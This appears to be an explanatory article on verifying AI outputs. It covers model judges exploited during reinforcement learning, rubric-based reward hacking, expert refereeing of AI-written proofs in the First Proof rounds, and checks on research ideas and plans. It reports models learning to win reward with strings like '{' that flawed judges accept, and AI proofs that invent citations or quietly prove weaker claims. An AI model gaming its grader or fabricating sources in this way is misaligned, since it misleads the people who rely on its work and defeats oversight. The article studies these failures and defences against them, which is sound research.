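The same comparison explains why one exploit sometimes replaced another. In one run, the judge accepted "{" on 69% of problems and "Thought process:" on 86%. The model produced "{" more often and exploited it first, at step 40. As "{" filled the groups, the average reward rose towards 0.69, but "Thought process:" still tended to earn more than that. The model began exploiting "Thought process:" at step 50, and by step 300 it had replaced "{". Exposure before training predicts the first exploit but not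 these later changes.

Difficulty may not fully explain the gap in the size of the push, because the hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources. But the gap remained when Lyu and colleagues looked at problems from only one source.

### Judges that resisted

xVerify, a small model trained to label answers as correct or incorrect without writing out any reasoning, was the most resistant judge in both sets of training experiments. Its smaller version accepted each of Lyu and colleagues' 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, and no model exploited it. Huang and colleagues trained a model against a larger version, and the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's verdicts throughout. They suggest that judges that write out their reasoning are easier to mislead because a misleading answer has more text to influence. That can't be the only reason, because Zhao and colleagues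 also told their general-purpose judges to output only YES or NO, and many still accepted a colon as an answer. Training on labelled right and wrong answers probably matters as well.

Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter judge to reject these strings. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. The resulting judge accepted the ten strings 0.1% of the time on average and agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples, which alone cut the average rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. The fragments mainly helped with the strings the judge still accepted too often, cutting the highest rate for any string from 11.5% to 2.9%. However, these tests used fixed strings, and a model in training can try many others.

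Newer general-purpose models can also accept wrong answers. Lyu and colleagues tested two released in 2026. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems, "True" on 0.4%, and none of the other patterns. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rejected nearly everything except "{", which it accepted on 84.7% of problems.

Blocking a known flaw may only lead the model to exploit another. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected one pattern, and the model exploited another pattern each time. Two of these runs blocked the pattern that the model had originally exploited first, which delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) reports that models given flawed software tests similarly turned to whichever gaps still earned a reward.

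Another approach is to give the model judge less to decide. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which an AI assistant handles email, calendars and other apps on a simulated phone. Its grader checks every action that changes something against a list of correct actions. It requires exact matches for details such as identification numbers and uses a model judge only for flexible text, such as the wording of a message. On 450 hand-labelled attempts, 99% of those the grader approved were correct, compared with 53% for a model judge working alone. Strings of complex code in the text fields could still overwhelm the model judge and lead it to approve wrong answers, so Froger and colleagues added checks against such hacking to the comparison of flexible text.

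### Rubrics and what they leave out

Many questions in medicine or science have no single reference answer. Developers often grade responses to such questions with a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for the specific question, each worth some number of points. A model judge decides which criteria the response meets, and the reward is the share of points earned.

Adding up points in this way can favour a response that misses what matters most. Suppose a medical rubric gives 4 points for the right diagnosis and 1 point for each of six easier items, such as advising the patient to see a doctor. A response with the right diagnosis and one easy item earns 5 points out of 10, while one with the wrong diagnosis and all six easy items earns 6. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies letting easy points make up for more important failures as a route to reward hacking. One alternative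 it considers is grouping criteria so that a response earns the points only if it meets every criterion in the group.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the judge's errors from gaps in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies served as a reference panel. Every 25 steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and measured how many all three panel models rejected.

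With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions. Both judges made the same kinds of error in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit when a response met only part of a criterion, credited claims that the response merely implied, or accepted responses that were on topic but did not make the required claim. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, the model trained with the weak judge improved until step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain.

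The rubric was a second problem, which the strong judge did not solve. When the panel of three models judged medical responses with a rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and nearly three times as long. About 90% of the rubric points rewarded a response for including something, and only about 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong, so a model can gain points by adding material.

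A stronger judge still reduced the damage. On a seven-point scale, overall quality on medical questions fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. On science questions, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. These ratings also come from a panel of models. The team checked the panel's use of rubrics against medical and science experts, but not its preferences without a rubric. For those comparisons, the team also told the panel to pay special attention to false claims and to include conciseness among the qualities it rated, which may have increased its preference for the untrained model's shorter responses.

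*RubricArmor* (2026) corrects defects in rubrics before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each step so that the model does not keep training on the same list. It also tracks the gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge from another model family. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such warning signs work by planting known biases in a judge, which makes it possible to identify when exploitation starts.

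Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. They have the model write responses with the rubric in view, then compare how probable those responses are with and without it. The two probabilities converge as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. With the weak judge, the probabilities stopped converging partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end. A developer could use this signal to stop training before the responses get worse by the rubric's standards, but it can't detect qualities the rubric leaves out.

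## Written proofs that experts later reject

A mathematical proof fails if any of its steps fails. An answer key can confirm the conclusion but not the argument, so someone has to read the proof, and few people know a research field well enough to judge it. In 2026, a group of mathematicians called First Proof ran three rounds of tests on AI-written proofs. The first round had no official graders, but expert referees read every submission in the second and third.

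### Convincing nonsense

On 5 February, eleven mathematicians invited anyone to prove ten lemmas (small theorems used to prove larger results) from their unreleased papers, and on 14 February they revealed their own proofs. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, language models had produced a confident proof of every lemma in the team's own trials, but only two of the proofs were correct.

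OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems on the same day, after a week's work by unreleased models with feedback from human experts. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought six had a high chance of being correct, but mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one. In *First Proof submissions*, OpenAI later stood by five (problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10). It no longer stood by its proof of problem 2, which it had first thought likely correct, after reading First Proof's official commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians.

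Google DeepMind's system, Aletheia, appeared to solve six problems, though experts disagreed about one of them, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Google said that no human had intervened. *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* notes that OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that a model retry a promising strategy, which broke the project's rules.

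Scientific American described most of the other submissions as "very convincing nonsense". A later article in the magazine explains that models overstate real results they cite, or make a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid of the First Proof team found the mistakes hard to anticipate because nobody who understood the vocabulary would make them. Fluent use of technical terms usually indicates understanding in a human's proof, but it is little evidence of understanding in a model's.

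Checking was also slow. In *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos counted two problems from their own attempt as "AI-solved" but noted that both proofs were still under audit.

### Journal-style verdicts

For the second round, in June, First Proof ran the systems itself, with no human help and a 24-hour limit. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the grading. Thirty mathematicians, three for each of ten new problems, met at Harvard for two days. Each submission went to two or three of them under an animal name that hid which system had written it. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more and that First Proof paid the graders.

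The editors combined the referees' reports into one of four verdicts:

- *Essentially flawless*: any disagreements are about style.
- *Minor revisions*: the proof has a few errors that are easy to correct.
- *Major revisions*: the strategy may work, but fixing a flaw in it takes significant effort.
- *Reject*: the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

The first two counted as passes. When a proof contained an error or gap, referees had to decide whether they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it and not need to check the correction themselves. If so, the proof needed only minor revisions.

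| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject | Passes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

All but ChatGPT are *harnesses*, programs that call a model many times and use models to check the work. Momus had technical faults during its run, so its score may understate what it can do.

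Of the 39 submissions, 22 failed. Five of these included an admission that they were incomplete, although one then continued as if the solution were complete. Such an admission saves the referee most of the work. Someone who knew the field had to refute the other 17.

ProofCouncil has no verdict on problem 6 because OpenAI server errors stopped it from producing an answer. Abouzaid and colleagues thought it might well have earned a top verdict, and Scientific American gave its score as "six or seven". Referees debated whether ProofCouncil's proof for problem 8 deserved rejection or major revisions, and one placed ChatGPT's proof for problem 10 between the same two verdicts. Neither decision affected the number of passes.

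A proof could pass without being publishable. The rules kept any correct and comprehensible solution out of the bottom two categories, however badly written or sourced. UCLA's solution to problem 7 passed even though its referees agreed it fell below publication standards. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 2 followed a published paper by Richard Schwartz almost line by line in places, down to its terminology and the labels B, T, D and H, without citing it. A human submission that did this would probably have been rejected immediately.

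### Where the errors were

Abouzaid and colleagues noticed that the systems tended to work out the routine parts carefully and rush the hardest step. A reader who checks a few passages at random will therefore mostly find sound mathematics. The hardest step often relied on a citation, which is slow to check because the reader has to find the cited paper and compare its exact conditions with what the proof needs.

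The crudest example came from ChatGPT on problem 4, about maps between four-dimensional boxes. It quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the problem and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of a paper by Larry Guth, the mathematician who had set the problem. The paper contains no such statement. The rest of the proof followed trivially from the quoted theorem, and all three referees noticed the fabrication.

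On problem 3, about sums of random variables, both UCLA's system and ChatGPT relied on a comparison lemma that does not appear in the sources they cited. The referees built an explicit counterexample to UCLA's version. They also noted that a slightly weaker form of ChatGPT's lemma was an unproved conjecture.

ChatGPT's error on problem 5 was much harder to see. The problem asked whether an equation for a randomly fluctuating curve has at most one *invariant measure*, a statistical equilibrium that persists once the curve reaches it. ChatGPT cited a result about where the curve can go from a given starting point and applied it to every starting point, but the result holds only for almost every one. Any exceptions have zero probability under the known equilibrium, but a second equilibrium could lie entirely among them, so the argument did not rule one out. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a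 non-expert would struggle to isolate this error.

ProofCouncil's proof for problem 8 relied on a fact that it wrongly claimed was in the literature. One of its citations covered only a special case, and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true but would take substantial work to prove, so a proof can fail even if every mathematical statement in it is true.

Other submissions addressed something other than the stated problem. On problem 4, UCLA's system proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. On problem 10, Momus invented a definition of the central concept, which made its whole strategy irrelevant. On problem 6, Momus split the proof into cases, solved an easy one, and finished with an unjustified claim. The referees found no mathematical error before that claim.

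Comparing only the conclusions would have missed many of these failures. On Problem 8, a yes-or-no question, three of the four systems argued for the correct answer, yes, but none of their proofs passed. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) used a language model to compare its system's third-round results with the published answers, and cautions that such grades are not reviews of the proofs.

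### A false proof, line by line

The short false proof below combines several of these errors. *Fermat's little theorem* implies that every prime number p divides 2ᵖ − 2. For instance, 5 divides 2⁵ − 2 = 30. The proof is meant to establish the reverse, that if an odd number n greater than 1 divides 2ⁿ − 2, then n is prime.

| Line | Proof | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suppose n divides 2ⁿ − 2 but is not prime. Let p be its smallest prime factor, and write n = pm, with m greater than 1. | Correct. Since n is odd, p is at least 3. |
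| 2 | By Fermat's little theorem, 2ᵖ leaves remainder 2 when divided by p. | Correct. |
| 3 | Since 2ⁿ = (2ᵖ)ᵐ, the numbers 2ⁿ and 2ᵐ leave the same remainder when divided by p. | Correct. Replacing 2ᵖ with 2 does not change the remainder. |
| 4 | By the same theorem, 2ᵐ leaves remainder 2 only if m is 1 or p. Here m is neither, so the remainder is not 2. | Wrong. The theorem does not exclude other values of m, and m can equal p. |
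| 5 | So p does not divide 2ⁿ − 2. But p divides n, which divides 2ⁿ − 2. This is a contradiction, so n is prime. | This would follow if line 4 were true. |

Line 4 cites a real theorem for something the theorem does not establish. If p is 3 and m is 5, then 2ᵐ is 32, which leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3. The line also skips the case where n is the square of a prime, such as 9, because m then equals p. The careful algebra in the earlier lines may lead a reader to trust this one.

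A reader who tries a few small numbers in line 4 will find the error within a minute, but testing the conclusion would expose it much more slowly. A computer that tried every odd number from 3 to 339 would find no exception. The first exception is 341, which is 11 × 31. Since 2¹⁰ = 1,024 = 3 × 341 + 1, 2¹⁰ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 341, and so does 2³⁴⁰, which is (2¹⁰)³⁴. So 2³⁴¹ leaves remainder 2, and 341 divides 2³⁴¹ − 2.

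### The third round

In October, First Proof tested five systems on ten new problems. Its *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution, so a copied or badly written proof is no longer scored on the same scale as a wrong one. Correctness ran from −1 to 1, and a proof passed if its referees' scores averaged at least 0.5. Negative scores, which *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes as counting the burden of reading incorrect proofs, gave systems a reason to submit nothing rather than a wrong proof.

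| System | Main models | Passes out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Every problem was solved by at least one system. According to First Proof (2026), ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra's cost $36, both less than the corresponding runs in June. Siege declined to answer five problems, which saved the referees from reading five more proofs but earned it a zero on each. Of the five proofs it submitted, three passed and two failed. Humanize, the only system built on a model that anyone can download, made major errors in every submission. *From Solvers to Research* warns against combining the June and October scores into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

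Citations improved but remained weak. Referees judged them adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. Web access may not fully solve the problem. In *First Proof, Second Proof*, Gilbert, a mathematician who wrote a problem for the second round, recalls that models without web access invented references in preliminary tests. But the group also discussed signs that proofs from these offline models were more likely to be correct.

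Few subjects have enough experts to grade proofs this way as fast as AI systems now write them. In June, First Proof needed 30 experts to judge 39 submissions. On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 42% came with a complete proof that the Lean program had checked, which leaves more than 200 for people to check. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues regard repairs on that scale as normal in research mathematics.

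### Models as graders of proofs

Model judges could read large numbers of proofs, but according to *QEDBench* (2026), a test built on university-level mathematics, standard model judges correlate poorly with experts. The most detailed evidence on harder proofs comes from Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*. They started from correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a proof-writing contest for school students. For each of 48 test cases, they chose a target grade from 0 to 7 and inserted subtle errors that should lower the score to that grade. Two experts then graded the results.

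The team measured agreement with *quadratic weighted kappa*, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. It penalises each disagreement by its square, so a four-point difference counts 16 times as much as a one-point difference. The kappa between the two experts was 0.76. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and came within one point 85% of the time.

None of the 14 models in the main comparison reached 0.70, a common minimum for automated scoring in education, even when given a correct solution and a marking scheme. Without those, the best model reached 0.53. Some smaller models did worse with the extra material because they failed to follow the correct solution and invented content. A mathematician with a new theorem faces the harder case, because nobody has written a reference proof or a marking scheme for it.

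Making test cases by hand is slow, so the team built *TROJAN*, a method that has a model insert the errors:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 receives a correct solution, the marking scheme and a target score for each part of the proof.
2. It closely paraphrases the parts that should earn full marks and inserts errors into the others.
3. With a separate prompt, the same model checks whether the errors match the target scores and suggests changes.
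4. It revises the proof until two checks in a row find a match, or until it has made five rounds of changes.

Experts regraded 50 of these proofs, and 83% of their grades were within one point of the target. Models' agreement with the intended grades was 0.07 higher on the kappa scale for TROJAN's adversarial proofs for the 2025 Olympiad than for the handmade set, so people hid errors slightly better than TROJAN did. Training Qwen3.5-27B on TROJAN's proofs raised its agreement from 0.36 to 0.47 when it had the reference solution and marking scheme. Without them, its agreement reached only 0.06.

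Ospanov and colleagues also propose a grader called MABGrader, which makes the possible grades compete. A model first writes a defence of every grade from 0 to 7. The same model then acts as a judge and rates how fair a defence is, which the program converts to a number between 0 and 1. After trying each grade once, the program repeatedly picks the grade with the highest value of

average rating + 0.25 × √(2 ln t / N)

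Here t is the current round number, and N is how many times the program has tried that grade. The second term is larger for grades with fewer ratings, so one unlucky rating does not eliminate a grade. Statisticians call this a *multi-armed bandit* method, after a gambler choosing among slot machines. For the handmade set, the table compares 16 rounds of this method with a majority vote of 16 ordinary attempts using an existing prompt, ProofGrader.

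| Model | Agreement, majority vote | Agreement, MABGrader | Average excess over experts' grade, majority vote | Average excess, MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 | −0.71 points | −0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.63 | +1.33 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 | +1.89 | −0.98 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 | +2.21 | +0.20 |

With the majority vote, three of the four models overscored faulty proofs by 1.3 to 2.2 points on average, the kind of error that lets false proofs through. MABGrader removed most of this overscoring but made Qwen3.5-27B a harsh grader. It did not improve DeepSeek-V4-Flash's agreement with the experts, which was already the highest of the four. MABGrader also needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it can't yet grade a proof of a new theorem.

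TROJAN's proofs are a milder test of graders than their name suggests, because the method aims for a target grade and doesn't adapt to the errors a grader misses. A model trained on a grader's verdicts would learn which errors those are. A grader can do well on ordinary responses and still fail badly on others, as did the model judges that came to accept "{" as an answer.

The First Proof harnesses put a weaker version of this pressure on their model reviewers, since they keep revising a proof while other models criticise it. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) describes one harness, ProofCouncil, in which several chatbots vet or improve ChatGPT's answers. In June, ProofCouncil passed two problems that ChatGPT alone had failed, but false citations in its proof for problem 8 remained after the review. UCLA's harness used the same base model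 as OpenAI's entry and cost about 40 times as much, yet passed the same five problems. In October, ProofCouncil did better than GPT-6 Astra alone, while MerLean, which also used GPT-6 Astra, passed three fewer problems than the model alone.

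## Plans and research ideas that look good until carried out

A reader with enough knowledge and time can settle whether a mathematical proof works, because the whole argument is on the page. But a research proposal rests on a prediction that a method will work, and that prediction can turn out wrong even if the proposal contains no mistake a reader could find. Reviewers still have to judge proposals in advance, because their verdicts determine which work gets done.

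### Judging ideas on paper

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared a language model's research ideas with those of experts in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. All the ideas concerned prompting, which means improving a model's results by changing its instructions. The team paid 49 researchers to write one idea each and built a program around Claude 3.5 Sonnet to produce ideas on the same topics. The program selected 49 of its ideas, and a team member picked another set of 49 from them by hand. These two sets shared 17 ideas, so with the researchers' 49 there were 130 different ideas in all. A model rewrote every proposal in one style, and in a small test experts could not tell the researchers' ideas from the program's.

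Seventy-nine researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing whether a person or the program had written each one. They rated the program's own top choices as more novel than the human-written ones (5.64 against 4.84) and slightly less feasible (6.34 against 6.61), though the difference in feasibility could easily be due to chance. Feasibility had little bearing on their overall scores, with a correlation of 0.10 compared with 0.85 for excitement.

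The reviewers also disagreed a lot. The team split each idea's reviewers into two groups and checked whether both placed the same ideas near the top or bottom. The groups agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 71.9% for reviews of finished papers at a major conference.

Nobody had trained the model on these reviewers' scores, but the program did select among its ideas. It wrote 4,000 per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and used Claude to rank them in a tournament. The team had chosen this ranking method because it could often tell accepted conference papers from rejected ones. But on the study's ideas, its rankings matched the reviewers' only 53.3% of the time, so the selection did little to favor ideas that exploited the reviewers' particular weaknesses.

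### Carrying the ideas out

In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited researchers to do the experiments. Each chose some topics and received a random idea from them, without being told whether it came from a researcher or a model. Of the 66 who began, 43 finished, 19 with a researcher's idea and 24 with a model's. One stopped because the idea was too vague to carry out, and the others stopped for personal reasons. The 43 who finished spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote up their results as four-page papers. Then 58 reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

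| Average score (1 to 10) | Researchers' ideas, before and after | Model's ideas, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 to 4.90 | 5.78 to 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 to 4.48 | 5.65 to 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 to 4.78 | 6.00 to 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 to 3.97 | 5.38 to 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the researchers' ideas on all four measures. The model's scores also ended lower, but with only 43 ideas, those final differences could be due to chance.

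Reviewers got the average for the researchers' ideas about right, since it held steady after the experiments, but they could not tell which of those ideas would work. The correlation between an idea's expected effectiveness and its effectiveness score after the experiments was 0.02 for the researchers' ideas and 0.17 for the model's. Both sets of scores are noisy, which lowers any correlation, but a funder choosing among these proposals would have had the same noisy scores.

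The first reviewers, who read only the proposals, often made their scores conditional on the experiments succeeding, and the second group could see whether they had. One model-written idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", worked little better than asking a model to show empathy. The second group also noticed problems that a reader could in principle have found in the proposals, such as comparisons with only the weakest existing methods, measurements that other papers did not use, and heavy computing requirements. The first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked the weak comparisons and the computing requirements.

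### How far the result goes

The people doing the experiments could change details but not the proposed method. They made about three changes per idea in both groups of ideas, such as using newer models or adding a stronger comparison. For six of the model's ideas, they replaced a planned human-rater study with an automatic evaluation, which could have made the results less convincing, but leaving out those six did not change the conclusions. The second reviewers rated the papers from both groups as equally faithful to the original ideas, although the experimenters spent fewer hours on the model's ideas (94, against 113 for the other group).

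Chance may have exaggerated the drop. In the full 2024 study, the model's ideas led on expected effectiveness by 0.4 to 0.5 points, depending on who selected them. Among the ideas that people carried out, the lead was 1.17 points. If the extra lead came from a few generous reviews, it would probably have disappeared with new reviewers even without any experiments. That could account for 0.7 to 0.8 of the 1.83-point difference between the two groups' drops in effectiveness, leaving about one point attributable to execution.

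The ideas also came from a model released in June 2024 and covered only prompting, which takes few resources to test, so the study is weak evidence about the ideas current models produce. Its evidence about reviewers is less dated, because the reviewers also failed to predict which human ideas would work.

### A plan that a program can check

For some plans, someone can specify in advance each action's *preconditions*, the facts that must hold before it, and its *effects*, the facts it changes. Planning researchers write these in the Planning Domain Definition Language (*PDDL*). A standard example is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand moves blocks one at a time.

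| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table with nothing on it, and the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is on the table, and the hand is empty |
| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X, and nothing is on Y | X is on Y, and the hand is empty |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y with nothing on X, and the hand is empty | The hand holds X, and nothing is on Y |

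Suppose block C starts on top of A, while A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The plan below contains a step for each part of the goal.

| Step | Action | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Legal. The hand now holds C. |
| 2 | Put down C | Legal. All three blocks are on the table. |
| 3 | Pick up A | Legal. The hand now holds A. |
| 4 | Stack A on B | Legal. A is on B, as the goal requires. |
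| 5 | Pick up B | Illegal. A is on top of B. |
| 6 | Stack B on C | Not reached. |

A quick reader may see that step 4 puts A on B and step 6 puts B on C, and approve the plan. To reject it, the reader has to remember at step 5 that A is already on B. Putting B on C before moving A gives a plan that works.

A *plan validator* is a program that does this bookkeeping. The most widely used one is VAL (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004). It was first used to help check several thousand plans in a planning competition. VAL starts from the initial state and takes each action in turn, checking its preconditions and then applying its effects. If an action is illegal, VAL reports the step and the missing precondition. If every action is legal, VAL compares the final state with the goal. The plan above would fail that last test if it stopped after step 4, because B would not be on C.

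### Models that check their own plans

A language model can also check a plan for errors, and in 2023 many researchers hoped that models could improve their plans this way. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested the idea with GPT-4 on 100 Blocksworld problems. One copy of GPT-4 wrote a plan and another criticised it, and they repeated this until the critic approved a plan or they reached 15 rounds.

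| Method | Problems solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone, one attempt | 40 |
| GPT-4 with GPT-4 as critic | 55 |
| GPT-4 with VAL as critic | 88 |

The GPT-4 critic approved 92 final plans, including 54 of the 55 correct ones and 38 of the 45 wrong ones, a false-positive rate of 84%. Its rate on first attempts was probably lower. GPT-4 wrote a new plan whenever the critic caught a wrong one, so most of the wrong plans left at the end were ones the critic had missed. With VAL as critic, a user would at least have known which 12 problems remained unsolved.

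VAL helped mainly by correctly judging whether each plan was valid. In a test on 50 problems, GPT-4 solved 74% with only that verdict as feedback, and 86% when the feedback also included the first error. Listing every error did not raise the rate further.

Later work got much better results by making the critic imitate a validator. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, told models from 2024 to go through a plan action by action, list each action's preconditions, check them and write out the resulting state. On problems with three to five blocks, this raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate from 49.8% to 85.5%. Taking the majority verdict of five critiques raised it to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% the model reached with VAL's verdicts.

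Most of the improvement came from the step-by-step instructions. On problems with up to seven blocks, self-criticism with them raised success from about 56% to 79.5%, but only to 57.5% when the prompt just asked the model to reason through the plan and evaluate it. The critic's most common error was still accepting flawed plans, and it rarely rejected correct ones.

### Newer models and longer plans

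Newer models can judge almost perfectly whether a short plan is valid. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) tested models on plans from a standard benchmark. GPT-5 was right 99.6% of the time and GPT-4o 80.4%. The team also had GPT-5 translate each plan into a formal model for a program to check. This method was less accurate, at 95.9%, and 6.9% of the translations gave no usable result. Some plans passed the formal check even though the translation had not fully captured what they were meant to do.

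Models have also become much better at writing plans. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new problems and checked every answer with VAL. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-5 solved 205, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model added later, solved 245. The best conventional planning program solved 234. When the team replaced all meaningful names with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231.

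Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the original problems, and the plans can now be too long for a person to check. One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps. A reader who tracks each step correctly 99.9% of the time would have only about an 18% chance of checking that plan without a mistake, whereas VAL applies the same rules at every step.

Failed plans usually break a rule along the way. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 models, which are now old, and found an illegal action in 89% of the failed plans. In *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025), 58.3% of invalid plans broke a rule at the first action.

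Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also let the models act one step at a time in a simulated world, where an illegal action ended the attempt. The models could check the current state at any time, but did so before only 7.3% of their actions. The best success rate was 40%, compared with 78% for writing the whole plan in advance. Adding a model as critic did not help, because it had only the same history as the acting model. Some problems had no solution, and the models recognised this in just 9% of attempts. VAL cannot show that a problem is unsolvable, because rejecting one plan does not rule out every other plan.

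### What a valid plan establishes

A plan that VAL approves will reach the goal if the written description of the world is correct. The Blocksworld rules do not mention shape, so if B were a ball, a plan to stack A on B would pass but the tower would fall. The specification omits something important, and a simulation of a physical design can do the same.

A description can also be so strict that it rules out a plan known to work. In *Towards Automated Modeling Assistance*, Lin, Grastien and Bercher propose a way to repair such descriptions automatically.

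The validator may also have bugs. In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) found wrong plans that VAL accepts and correct ones that make it crash. They wrote a validator for part of PDDL and used a proof checker to show that it follows their definition of a valid plan. The proof rules out such bugs, but the validator still can't detect that B is a ball.

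These gaps matter more when a model trains against the validator. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) uses VAL's verdict as a training reward. This reward is much harder to exploit than a reader's approval because persuasive wording doesn't affect it. But a model could still learn to exploit a bug in the validator or an action that the description wrongly allows.

A research idea has no comparable description. To validate "ask the model to reconsider its answer", someone would have to state how that step affects accuracy, which is what the experiment is meant to find out. Business plans have the same problem, because nobody can list in advance how customers and competitors will react. Howey and colleagues note that even some goals, such as political, ambiguous or changeable ones, do not fit any planning language.

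Some preconditions of a research plan are easy to check. In the execution study, one of the model's ideas called for a dataset that does not exist, and another relied on two real datasets that lacked the information it needed. A reviewer who looked up the datasets would have found both problems before any experiment began.

### Forecasts and pilots

Fully testing each idea took about 100 hours, so it would be valuable to find the promising ones faster, for example by forecasting the results. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of ideas from published papers that had tested both on the same benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs to predict which idea had done better, and let it search earlier papers for relevant evidence. On 1,585 new pairs, it was right 77% of the time, while leading models without this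 training did no better than guessing.

The team also gave 45 of the pairs to experts, five per pair, who spent about nine minutes on each. A majority of the five picked the better idea in 22 pairs, and the trained system picked it in 29. A difference of seven pairs leaves the size of the system's advantage uncertain. On unpublished ideas from the execution study, the system was right 63.6% of the time. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar approach to smaller models, using 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards.

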